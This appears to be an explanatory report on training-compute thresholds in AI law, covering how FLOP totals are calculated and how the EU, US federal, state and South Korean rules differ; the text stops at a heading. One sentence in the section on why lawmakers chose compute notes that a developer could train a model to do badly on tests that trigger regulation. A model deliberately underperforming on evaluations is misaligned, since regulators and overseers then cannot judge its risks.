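# Training-Compute Thresholds in AI Law: The EU, the United States and Other Jurisdictions Compared

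## What is a training-compute threshold, and how is it calculated?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to produce an AI model. A training-compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law attaches some consequence to the model or its developer. The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats a general-purpose AI model (one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks) as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, unless the provider shows otherwise. In the US, an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025 set the threshold at 10^26 operations. California adopted the same number in a 2025 law.

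The number 10^25 is a one followed by twenty-five zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as large. A developer with 16,000 AI chips reaches 10^25 in under three weeks but needs half a year to reach 10^26.

### Operations and speed

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. AI training mostly uses numbers in floating-point format, the computer's version of scientific notation, so the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model consists of many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the computer runs data through the model to get a prediction, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers together, so anyone who knows the size of the tables can count the operations.

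A chip's speed is a separate quantity, measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s is then the car's speed. In an example from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so one A100 running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP. At that rate, it would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

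The 2023 executive order set a limit of each kind (Federal Register, 2023). It required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is a total, and on any computing cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, which is a speed. Some writers on AI policy confuse the two. Harned's law-firm note, *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, gives the cluster limit as 10^20 FLOPs, without "per second". One A100 chip could perform that many operations in about four days. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the opposite mistake and gives the unit for model thresholds as operations per second. Reaching a speed of 10^26 FLOP/s would take a hundred billion chips of the kind that companies used to train leading models in 2024.

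### From chips to a total

A developer that knows its hardware can find the total by multiplying four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the manufacturer's rating. Utilisation is the share of that speed that the training run actually achieves.

Suppose a developer has 16,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s each, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100. At full speed the cluster would perform 1.6×10^19 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation it performs 6.4×10^18 FLOP/s, or about 5.5×10^23 FLOP a day, so it passes 10^25 FLOP after about 18 days and 10^26 FLOP after about 181 days. Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3 models on up to 16,000 H100s, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

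Three of the four numbers are on an invoice or in a log, but utilisation is harder to determine. A chip spends much of its time waiting, because memory delivers data more slowly than the processor can use it, and because thousands of chips on one job must exchange results over a network. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, collects reported rates from 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 to 62% for a Google system. *Estimation*, the method notes for Epoch AI's database of models, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. Across that typical range, the 16,000-chip cluster reaches 10^25 in 14 to 24 days, whereas a calculation that ignored utilisation would give seven days.

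### From model size and training data

The other method needs no hardware data at all. For a language model trained once through its data, the total is approximately

training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of one. The six comes from the way training works. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP. The computer then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. This costs about twice as much as the forward step and adds another four.

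GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 3.15×10^23 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the EU threshold. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists nearly the same figure, 3.14×10^23. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, Epoch AI's method adjusts the formula to count only the active ones.

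Developers can also use the formula to work out whether a planned model will cross a threshold, since they choose its size and the amount of data before training starts. A model with 400 billion parameters uses 2.4 trillion FLOP per token, so it crosses 10^25 FLOP after about 4.2 trillion tokens and 10^26 after about 42 trillion.

Epoch AI prefers this count to the hardware method where both are possible, since it needs no guess about utilisation. In the few cases where the institute could apply both, the results differed by a factor of 1.7 at most. Some published agreements between the methods are weak evidence of accuracy because the two estimates are not independent. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates a utilisation of 49% for an earlier Meta model with 65 billion parameters, which ran on 2,048 A100s for about 21 days. With that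 rate, the hardware formula gives 5.7×10^23 FLOP, against 5.5×10^23 from size and data. But the 49% was calculated from the number of tokens that each chip processed per second, so the two totals were bound to be close.

Outsiders usually have much less information. A developer may not publish a model's size, its training data or the chips used, and estimates then rest on press reports and guesses. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three grades, with error margins of factors of 3, 10 and 31 in either direction, and its estimate for GPT-4 is in the least certain grade. With a tenfold margin, a model estimated at 3×10^25 could be below the EU threshold or above the American one.

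Smaller discrepancies come from the unit. Chips generally perform a multiplication and an addition as one combined instruction, which Epoch AI counts as two FLOP and some measuring software counts as one. Heim and Koessler are not very concerned about such details because the compute behind the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a factor of 1.7 amounts to less than five months of growth. That is reasonable for tracking a trend, but the convention matters to a developer whose model comes to 0.9×10^25 FLOP under one and 1.8×10^25 under another, on either side of the EU's 10^25 threshold. The laws also differ over which stages of training count toward the total, and that can matter more than the convention.

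### Why lawmakers chose compute

Compute appealed to lawmakers mainly because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. Researchers have found that a model's loss, the measure of its prediction error, falls smoothly and predictably as training compute grows along with data and parameters. These relationships are known as scaling laws. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Pistillo and co-authors describe how early, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic and later ones jumped well above chance at about 2×10^22 FLOP. Developers have acted on the link between compute and capability. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train frontier models grew by a factor of four to five each year after 2018, as companies bought more and faster chips and ran them for longer. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece in Transformer, defends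 thresholds on the grounds that the leading language models have consistently been the ones with the most training compute.

Another advantage of compute thresholds is that a developer can know before training whether a model will cross one. The preamble to the EU's AI Act relies on this, noting that training takes considerable planning and an upfront allocation of computing. Tests of dangerous abilities can only be run once the model exists. Pistillo et al. point out other weaknesses of these tests: results shift with small changes in the wording of a prompt, testers can show that a model has a certain ability but struggle to show that it lacks one, and a developer could train a model to do badly on a test that triggers regulation. By contrast, a developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold, with the same algorithms, gets a weaker model.

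An operation count is the same on any hardware, as Hooker (2024) grants in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* before criticising the thresholds. Outsiders can in principle check the count without seeing the model's design or data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that large computing facilities are hard to hide, that governments can deny access to chips, and that only a few firms make them.

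The last consideration is cost, which perhaps has the most political weight because it keeps universities and small firms out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips costs about $7 million for a 10^25 run and $70 million for a 10^26 run, assuming $1.80 per H100 per hour, a rate they consider rather optimistic. At that rate, the 6.9 million chip-hours in the 16,000-chip example would cost about $12.5 million, so their estimate for a 10^25 run implies utilisation nearer 70% than the example's 40%. These figures exclude staff and the experiments that precede the final run. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop. Heim and Koessler also cite a finding that the computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years, so a fixed threshold protects small developers a little less each year.

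### The objection that compute is only a proxy

Lawmakers worry about the harm a model might do, and its training compute is at best an indirect sign of that. Hooker, a computer scientist, made the best-known version of this criticism in 2024. A compute threshold puts two models with the same training compute in the same class, even if one has had safety training and the other, which has not, is far more dangerous. Small models have also improved quickly. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best score among those with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She adds that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number.

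Developers can improve a finished model by training it further on narrower tasks or by giving it tools. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, which is about the size of the gap between the EU and US thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and gets comparable ability with much less compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that a model can stay under the threshold in training but perform like a larger one if it receives far more compute each time someone uses it. However, a user who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual compute might not be able to use most of it effectively.

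Hooker's evidence and the defenders' evidence can both be sound, because they mostly concern different comparisons. At any one date, the most capable models have tended to be those trained with the most compute. Over several years, however, the same amount of compute produces increasingly capable models. Pistillo and co-authors cite research suggesting that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace holds, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 10^25 in two and a half years. The leaderboard comparison also involves models far below the legal thresholds. A model with 13 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens uses about 1.6×10^23 FLOP, so the result is weak evidence about how models above 10^25 compare with one another, though it does bear on whether models below that level are harmless.

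Defenders concede most of this. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with abilities and abilities with risk. Because each correlation is imperfect, they call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and argue that the threshold should serve as an initial filter. It picks out a small group of models for closer inspection, and tests and risk assessments then determine what the developer must do. EU law already uses a threshold this way in the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create, though reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous. Pistillo and co-authors take the same position, calling the threshold a filter and a trigger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the governor's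 request, also takes this position and describes thresholds in general as "often imperfect but necessary tools".

A compute threshold works well as a filter when it flags a harmless model, because the developer pays for some tests and may have nothing more to do. It works much less well for dangerous models below the line, which it leaves uninspected. Pistillo and co-authors cite MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool. When researchers set it to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, some of them known chemical agents. No threshold near 10^25 would catch such a tool. Heim and Koessler leave such cases partly to other laws, and the EU's Act lets the European Commission designate a model below the line as a systemic risk. Both remedies depend on an official noticing the model some other way.

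Heim and Koessler offer a partial justification for the numbers. Based on the models of mid-2024, they interpret 10^25 as a threshold at the frontier, meant to capture the most advanced existing models, and 10^26 as a threshold just beyond it, meant for future models. This explains where each threshold sits relative to other models, but it does not show that anything dangerous begins there. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) also shows that a fixed threshold captures more models every year as the frontier advances.

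### What crossing a threshold can trigger

Training compute is a crude measure, and how much that matters depends on what happens to a developer whose model crosses the threshold. Laws and proposals attach very different consequences to crossing it.

| Consequence | What crossing the line does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption | The law treats the model as risky until its developer shows otherwise | EU AI Act, 10^25 |
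| Report | The developer must inform the government | US executive order of 2023, 10^26 |
| Publication duty | The developer must make safety information public | California's law of 2025, 10^26 |
| Licence | The developer needs official permission to train or release the model | Proposed US legislation |
| Ban | Nobody may train or release the model, with narrow exceptions | Proposals for an international pause |

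One law can combine several of these. In the EU, the presumption brings further duties, including notifying the Commission and assessing the model's risks. A law can also put the duty on someone other than the developer, as with know-your-customer rules that would make cloud providers identify and report the customers behind very large training runs.

Heim and Koessler suggest that the cruder a measure is, the cheaper and easier to reverse the duties it triggers should be. A reporting duty fits this rule easily, and so does a presumption that the developer has a real chance to rebut. Some sceptics accept thresholds only for limited uses like these. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* accepts them as a way to get the leading companies talking to the US government about their plans, but predicts that they will fail as a basis for rules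 that impose real costs.

A licensing scheme can use a compute threshold as a filter. Under the proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a US bill that Pistillo and co-authors describe, developers of lower-compute models would register and run benchmark tests, while developers of higher-compute models would submit a safety plan and obtain a permit before training or release. Compute would determine who must apply for a permit, and officials would judge the application on other grounds. The US federal government has so far avoided licensing, and the executive order on "covered frontier models" that President Trump issued in 2026 only expands voluntary oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

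When a compute threshold is used as a ban, the number alone decides whether a training run may go ahead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) rejects this use because training compute is a less direct measure of risk than a model's abilities, which are themselves an imperfect guide. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also starts from the difficulty of knowing the risks, but it proposes a threshold that would halt development. Tests can find only the failures that testers think to look for, while a limit on compute at least applies to failures nobody has imagined. The two papers disagree less about how well compute measures risk than about whether it is worse to halt a harmless training run or to allow a catastrophic one.

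## What do the laws of the EU, the United States and other countries say?

Existing compute thresholds trigger duties to assess a model's risks, publish documents about it or report accidents. No law in force uses one to ban a training run. As of December 2026, the EU applies a threshold of 10^25 operations, and California and South Korea each apply one of 10^26. New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same 10^26 threshold, which take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government set a threshold in 2023, withdrew it in 2025 and now enforces none.

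Exceeding a training-compute threshold has different legal effects in different places. In the EU, exceeding 10^25 floating-point operations creates a presumption that the provider can contest. In California, a model above 10^26 is a frontier model by definition, but the heavier duties apply only if the developer's revenue also exceeds a set level. In South Korea, exceeding 10^26 is only one of three conditions.

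### The EU

A general-purpose model falls into the EU's systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Article 52 lets the provider argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite exceeding this threshold. The provider has to make that case, and the Commission decides whether to accept it.

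Under Article 51, the Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must then apply the criteria in an annex to the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces. These include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data and the amount of compute, so the compute used to train a model can still count toward its designation at 9×10^24 FLOP. The criteria also include test results and how widely people use the model. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A popular model could therefore have the same duties as one trained with ten times the compute.

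The EU has a second, lower threshold. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat training compute above 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided that it can generate language, images or video. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, notes that the figure is only indicative, so a model below it may still qualify and one above it may not. GPT-3, at about 3×10^23 FLOP, is above this threshold and far below the one for systemic risk.

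Models in higher tiers are subject to more duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, lists two basic duties for all general-purpose models, technical documentation and a copyright policy. Systemic-risk models are subject to four more: model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers until 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

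Six days before the fining power began, the EU amended the Act to make it easier to comply with. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. None of its 43 amendments changes Article 51, Article 52 or the annex of criteria, so the compute threshold remains 10^25. The Commission keeps its power to change that figure by delegated act.

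### The US federal government

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023), issued on 30 October, was the first of these instruments. It created a category called "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious danger to security. The order's examples, reproduced in an annotated version by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), include helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating cyberattacks. The order directed the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions that would trigger reports. Until the department did so, three numerical thresholds applied.

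Under its main threshold, Biden's executive order on AI covered any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order*. Including integer operations closed a gap, since some chips can do part of the training in whole-number formats.

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. These models probably got their own threshold because they are usually much smaller than language models and more directly relevant to biological weapons.

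The third threshold covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, but only if a network faster than 100 gigabits per second connected the machines. At about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, a cluster needs 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s to reach it. Whoever acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report it, even if nobody had trained a model on it. The cluster and model thresholds are reasonably consistent, since a cluster just large enough to be reportable, running at 40% utilisation, would take about 29 days to train a model with 10^26 operations.

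Biden based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. A president could therefore create or remove the thresholds without a vote in Congress. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it.

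The Biden administration used the 10^26 threshold a second time in its last week, when it issued an export-control rule known as the AI Diffusion rule. The rule restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Weights are a model's trained parameters, and a closed model is one whose developer does not publish them. Four months later, in May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

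Federal action since then has mostly selected companies or models by name or by agreement. CSIS describes the executive order of June 2026 as a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government access to models before release. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so it is not known whether officials use a compute figure to decide which models it covers. On 12 June, the government also used export controls to block non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Because these controls applied to specific models, they did not need a compute threshold. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, applies to the companies that signed it, so its scope does not depend on a compute figure either.

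Members of Congress have made three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, and none had become law by early December 2026. It is unclear whether any of them uses a compute figure.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with others in July, would require audits, incident reports and risk assessments. Its sponsors have presented these duties as tiered by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three need to define an advanced model or a frontier developer, and the obvious way to do so is by the number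 of operations used in training.

One US federal draft bill reportedly contains a compute threshold, the same 10^25 FLOP that the EU uses. David Sacks, an investor who served as President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in October 2026 that a bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress and would treat models above that threshold as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported his post without giving the bill's title. Sacks's account is a critic's, as he opposes the draft as written because he expects it to cover most of Silicon Valley in time.

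A federal statute could still override the state thresholds. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But by December, none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that none of the eleven bills had reached a vote of the full House.

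### US states

California's law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or who has started training one and intends to use that much compute.

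The law then divides frontier developers into two groups by revenue. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The table shows which duties apply to each group.

| Duty under California's law | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report with each new frontier model | Yes | |
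| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | |
| Make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | | Yes |

Summaries of the law often miss this distinction. CSIS, for example, describes it as covering only models whose developers have at least $500 million in revenue. Under the statute, a start-up with no revenue becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins a 10^26 training run. A well-funded start-up could afford such a run, which Heim and Koessler estimate would cost about $70 million. However, the law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up that fails to publish its required report therefore breaks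 the law without facing that penalty, although the whistleblower rules have separate remedies.

Under the affiliate rule, a small laboratory that belongs to a large corporation counts as large because its parent's revenue is added to its own.

Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, as well as developers who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model. In his veto message he objected that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones. That objection applies equally to the threshold in the law he signed a year later. The 2025 law differs mainly in imposing lighter duties. It mostly requires developers to publish and report information, while SB 1047 would have required them to be able to shut a model down completely. This fits the argument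 that a crude measure should trigger only light duties.

New York's RAISE Act now has the same definitions as California's law, but it started with different ones. CSIS describes an earlier version that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and costing at least $100 million, along with distilled models whose compute cost at least $5 million. Governor Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments brought the Act into line with California's. They also removed the rule for distilled models, so New York now has no threshold aimed at small models.

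The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's thresholds of 10^26 and $500 million. However, it applies only to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck) notes that California's law has neither the geographical limit nor the university exemption. New York also requires large frontier developers to file a statement with the state's financial regulator and pay a share of its costs before they develop or operate a frontier model there. The geographical limit probably matters little for commercial chatbots, which people in New York use, but it could matter for a model that a company trains in another state and keeps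 for internal use.

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI law. The Senate's version of the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), uses the same two figures. Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires large frontier developers to have an annual audit by an independent third party, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other states' laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), disclosure and whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, and the safety framework and audit duties begin a year later. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, October 2026) lists the same three states as having enacted frontier AI laws.

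Bills in other states were at earlier stages when CSIS surveyed them in June 2026. Massachusetts's S. 2630 copies the 10^26 and $500 million tests. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would instead apply to a model whose compute cost more than $5 million, if the developer had also spent more than $100 million on compute for its models in the previous 12 months. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, $5 million buys about 7×10^24 FLOP, so Michigan's threshold for a single model is a little below the EU's. As chips get cheaper, $5 million will buy more compute, so a model of a given size would eventually fall below the threshold without any action by lawmakers. CSIS thinks the $5 million figure is aimed at models like R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly cost about $6 million.

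### South Korea, China, the UK and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act leaves the training-compute threshold to a government decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP or more. The decree adds two conditions: the system must use the most advanced AI technology, and its risks must be able to seriously and widely affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The developer of a system that meets all three conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life and report the results to the science ministry.

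The EU's approach is nearly the reverse. A model above the EU threshold is in the class unless its provider shows otherwise, and officials can add models below it. South Korea's rule covers only systems that exceed the threshold and meet both of the other conditions, so a system below the threshold stays outside the rule however dangerous it is. The South Korean government has also said that it will hold back fines for at least a year, so the threshold has had little practical force so far.

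Chinese law has no compute threshold. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and require security assessments and registration for those that could influence public opinion. A company that offers a small model to a large audience can therefore have more duties than one that trains a very large model for internal use.

The UK has no compute threshold in law either. Its government promised in 2024 to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but the main check on these developers is still testing by the AI Security Institute, a government body that gets access to models through agreements with companies. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes AI research and use, and contains no compute threshold or penalties.

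The table gives the position in December 2026. "Unclear" means that it is not established whether the instrument uses a compute figure.

| Instrument | Number | Attaches to | Other tests | Force and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 | Model | Provider can rebut; Commission can designate models below the line | Binding; duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
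| EU guidelines of 2025 | 10^23 | Model | Must generate language, images or video | Indicative guidance |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26; more than 10^23 for biological sequences; 10^20 per second for clusters | Model or cluster | Network speed and single site for clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion rule | More than 10^26 | Model weights | Closed models only | Not enforced since May 2025 |
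| US executive order of June 2026 | Unclear | Model | Company takes part by choice | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | Unclear | Companies that signed | None | Voluntary; signed September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Unclear | Developer | Size of developer | Pending in Congress |
| MONITOR Act | Unclear | Model | Not known | Pending in Congress |
| SAFE AI Act | Unclear | Developer and model | Not known | Discussion draft |
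| Draft federal bill described by Sacks | 10^25, by his account | Model | Not known | Circulating in October 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Developer of the model | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Developer of the model | Same revenue test; link to New York; university exemption | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
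| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Developer of the model | Same revenue test | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | More than 10^26 | Developer of the model | Same revenue test | Bill; not law as of June 2026 |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 | None; $5 million of compute per model | Developer of the model | $100 million of compute in 12 months | Bill; not law as of June 2026 |
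| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | At least 10^26 | AI system | Most advanced technology; serious and wide risk | In force since January 2026; fines on hold for at least a year |
| China, UK, Japan | None | | | No statutory threshold |

### Where the two numbers came from

The United States set its threshold first, but the public record explains the choice poorly. The 2023 order gives no reason for 10^26 and presents it as a stopgap until the Commerce Department could define something better. The context suggests that the threshold was meant to cover only future models, much as Heim and Koessler interpret it. In July 2023 the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies that covered models more powerful than any then available. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model of that year, took about 2×10^25 FLOP to train, a fifth of the threshold.

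The EU set its threshold a few weeks later, in the negotiations that ended in December 2023. CSIS writes that the American threshold became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators as they worked on rules for the most powerful models. That may explain why the EU measured operations at all, but not why its threshold is ten times lower.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that the 10^25 figure was meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were developing at the time. If GPT-4 was the leading model, a threshold of 10^25 would have included it, but 10^26 would have been too high. The Act's preamble, in the copy published by Mishcon de Reya, calls the figure an "initial threshold" that should change as algorithms and hardware improve. Neither text cites a study showing that danger begins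 near 10^25. Both 10^25 and 10^26 are round powers of ten, which also suggests a rough judgement about where the leading models stood.

The states then adopted the order's threshold. The laws of California, New York and Illinois all repeat the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations", though Trump had revoked it before any of them passed. California's legislature said it limited its law to the top of the industry to follow the frontier without burdening smaller companies, and it accepted that those companies' models might one day need a law of their own. These reasons support a high threshold and a revenue test, but they would support 5×10^25 or 2×10^26 about as well as the number the legislature chose.

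## Do the laws count the same computing?

Every law with a compute threshold counts a model's main training run, but the EU also counts some computing that is missing from California's list. A developer can therefore arrive at two different totals for one model.

Training a language model takes several stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high grades. Many developers also use models to write training examples, called synthetic data, which uses computing power before training on those examples begins.

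### What goes into the total

The preamble to the EU's AI Act lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of activities whose compute counts toward the total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, apart from a list of exceptions. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so it is likely to dispute the figures of a provider that counts differently.

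California's law covers this in one sentence. The computing total "shall include" the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. The words "shall include" suggest that the list may be incomplete. Synthetic data is the hardest case, because generating examples before the main run does not modify a model, but a lawyer could argue that it is part of the computing used to train one.

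New York uses California's definition, including the cumulative count, according to Gluck. The New York Act also lets regulators make rules on how it works, which may let them settle questions about what counts. How South Korea treats each stage is unclear. Its threshold applies to an AI system, which may contain several models, so a developer there also needs to know whether to add up the models' totals.

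| Computing spent on | EU, toward 10^25 | California and New York, toward 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including rejected examples | No express rule |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | No express rule |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Need not count | No express rule |
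| Training a separate model to grade attempts | Need not count | No express rule |
| Training models whose weights the developer then merges | Counts | No express rule |
| Training a larger model that the developer distils | Need not count | No express rule |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Need not count | No express rule |

In the EU, whether discarded computing counts depends on why the developer discarded the work. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all 100 to find them. If an experiment in generating data fails and the developer throws the results away, none of its computing counts, because the model benefited only through what the staff learned. For the same reason, an abandoned pre-training run probably would not count. But if the developer starts the final model from the abandoned run's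 weights, the computing used to produce those weights counts.

California's list could be broader than the EU's in places. It includes reinforcement learning without exceptions, so the computing used to train a grading model might count in California, although a provider may leave it out in the EU.

### One model under both sets of rules

Suppose a developer spends 7×10^24 FLOP on pre-training, 2×10^24 on reinforcement learning and 3×10^24 on generating private synthetic data. The EU total is 1.2×10^25, so the law presumes systemic risk. California's total is either 9×10^24 or 1.2×10^25, depending on how one reads the statute, and both are far below 10^26.

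The EU verdict depends entirely on the synthetic data. The table changes the example in three ways.

| Version of the model | EU total | Over 10^25? | California total | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 1.2×10^25 | Yes | 9×10^24 or 1.2×10^25 | No |
| The synthetic data is publicly accessible | 9×10^24 | No | 9×10^24 or 1.2×10^25 | No |
| The developer discards all the synthetic data after a failed experiment | 9×10^24 | No | Probably 9×10^24 | No |
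| Every stage is ten times larger | 1.2×10^26 | Yes | 9×10^25 or 1.2×10^26 | Depends on the synthetic data |

Because of the exception for public data, two developers could train identical models on identical examples, yet only the one whose examples were private would be over the threshold. The Commission made the exception because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public data.

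In the tenfold version, the uncertain classification is now California's, where the model is a frontier model only if generating the data counts. If it does not, a model with these proportions would reach California's threshold of 10^26 only when its total on the EU's count was 1.33×10^26, about 13 times the EU's threshold of 10^25.

### The lower EU threshold uses a narrower count

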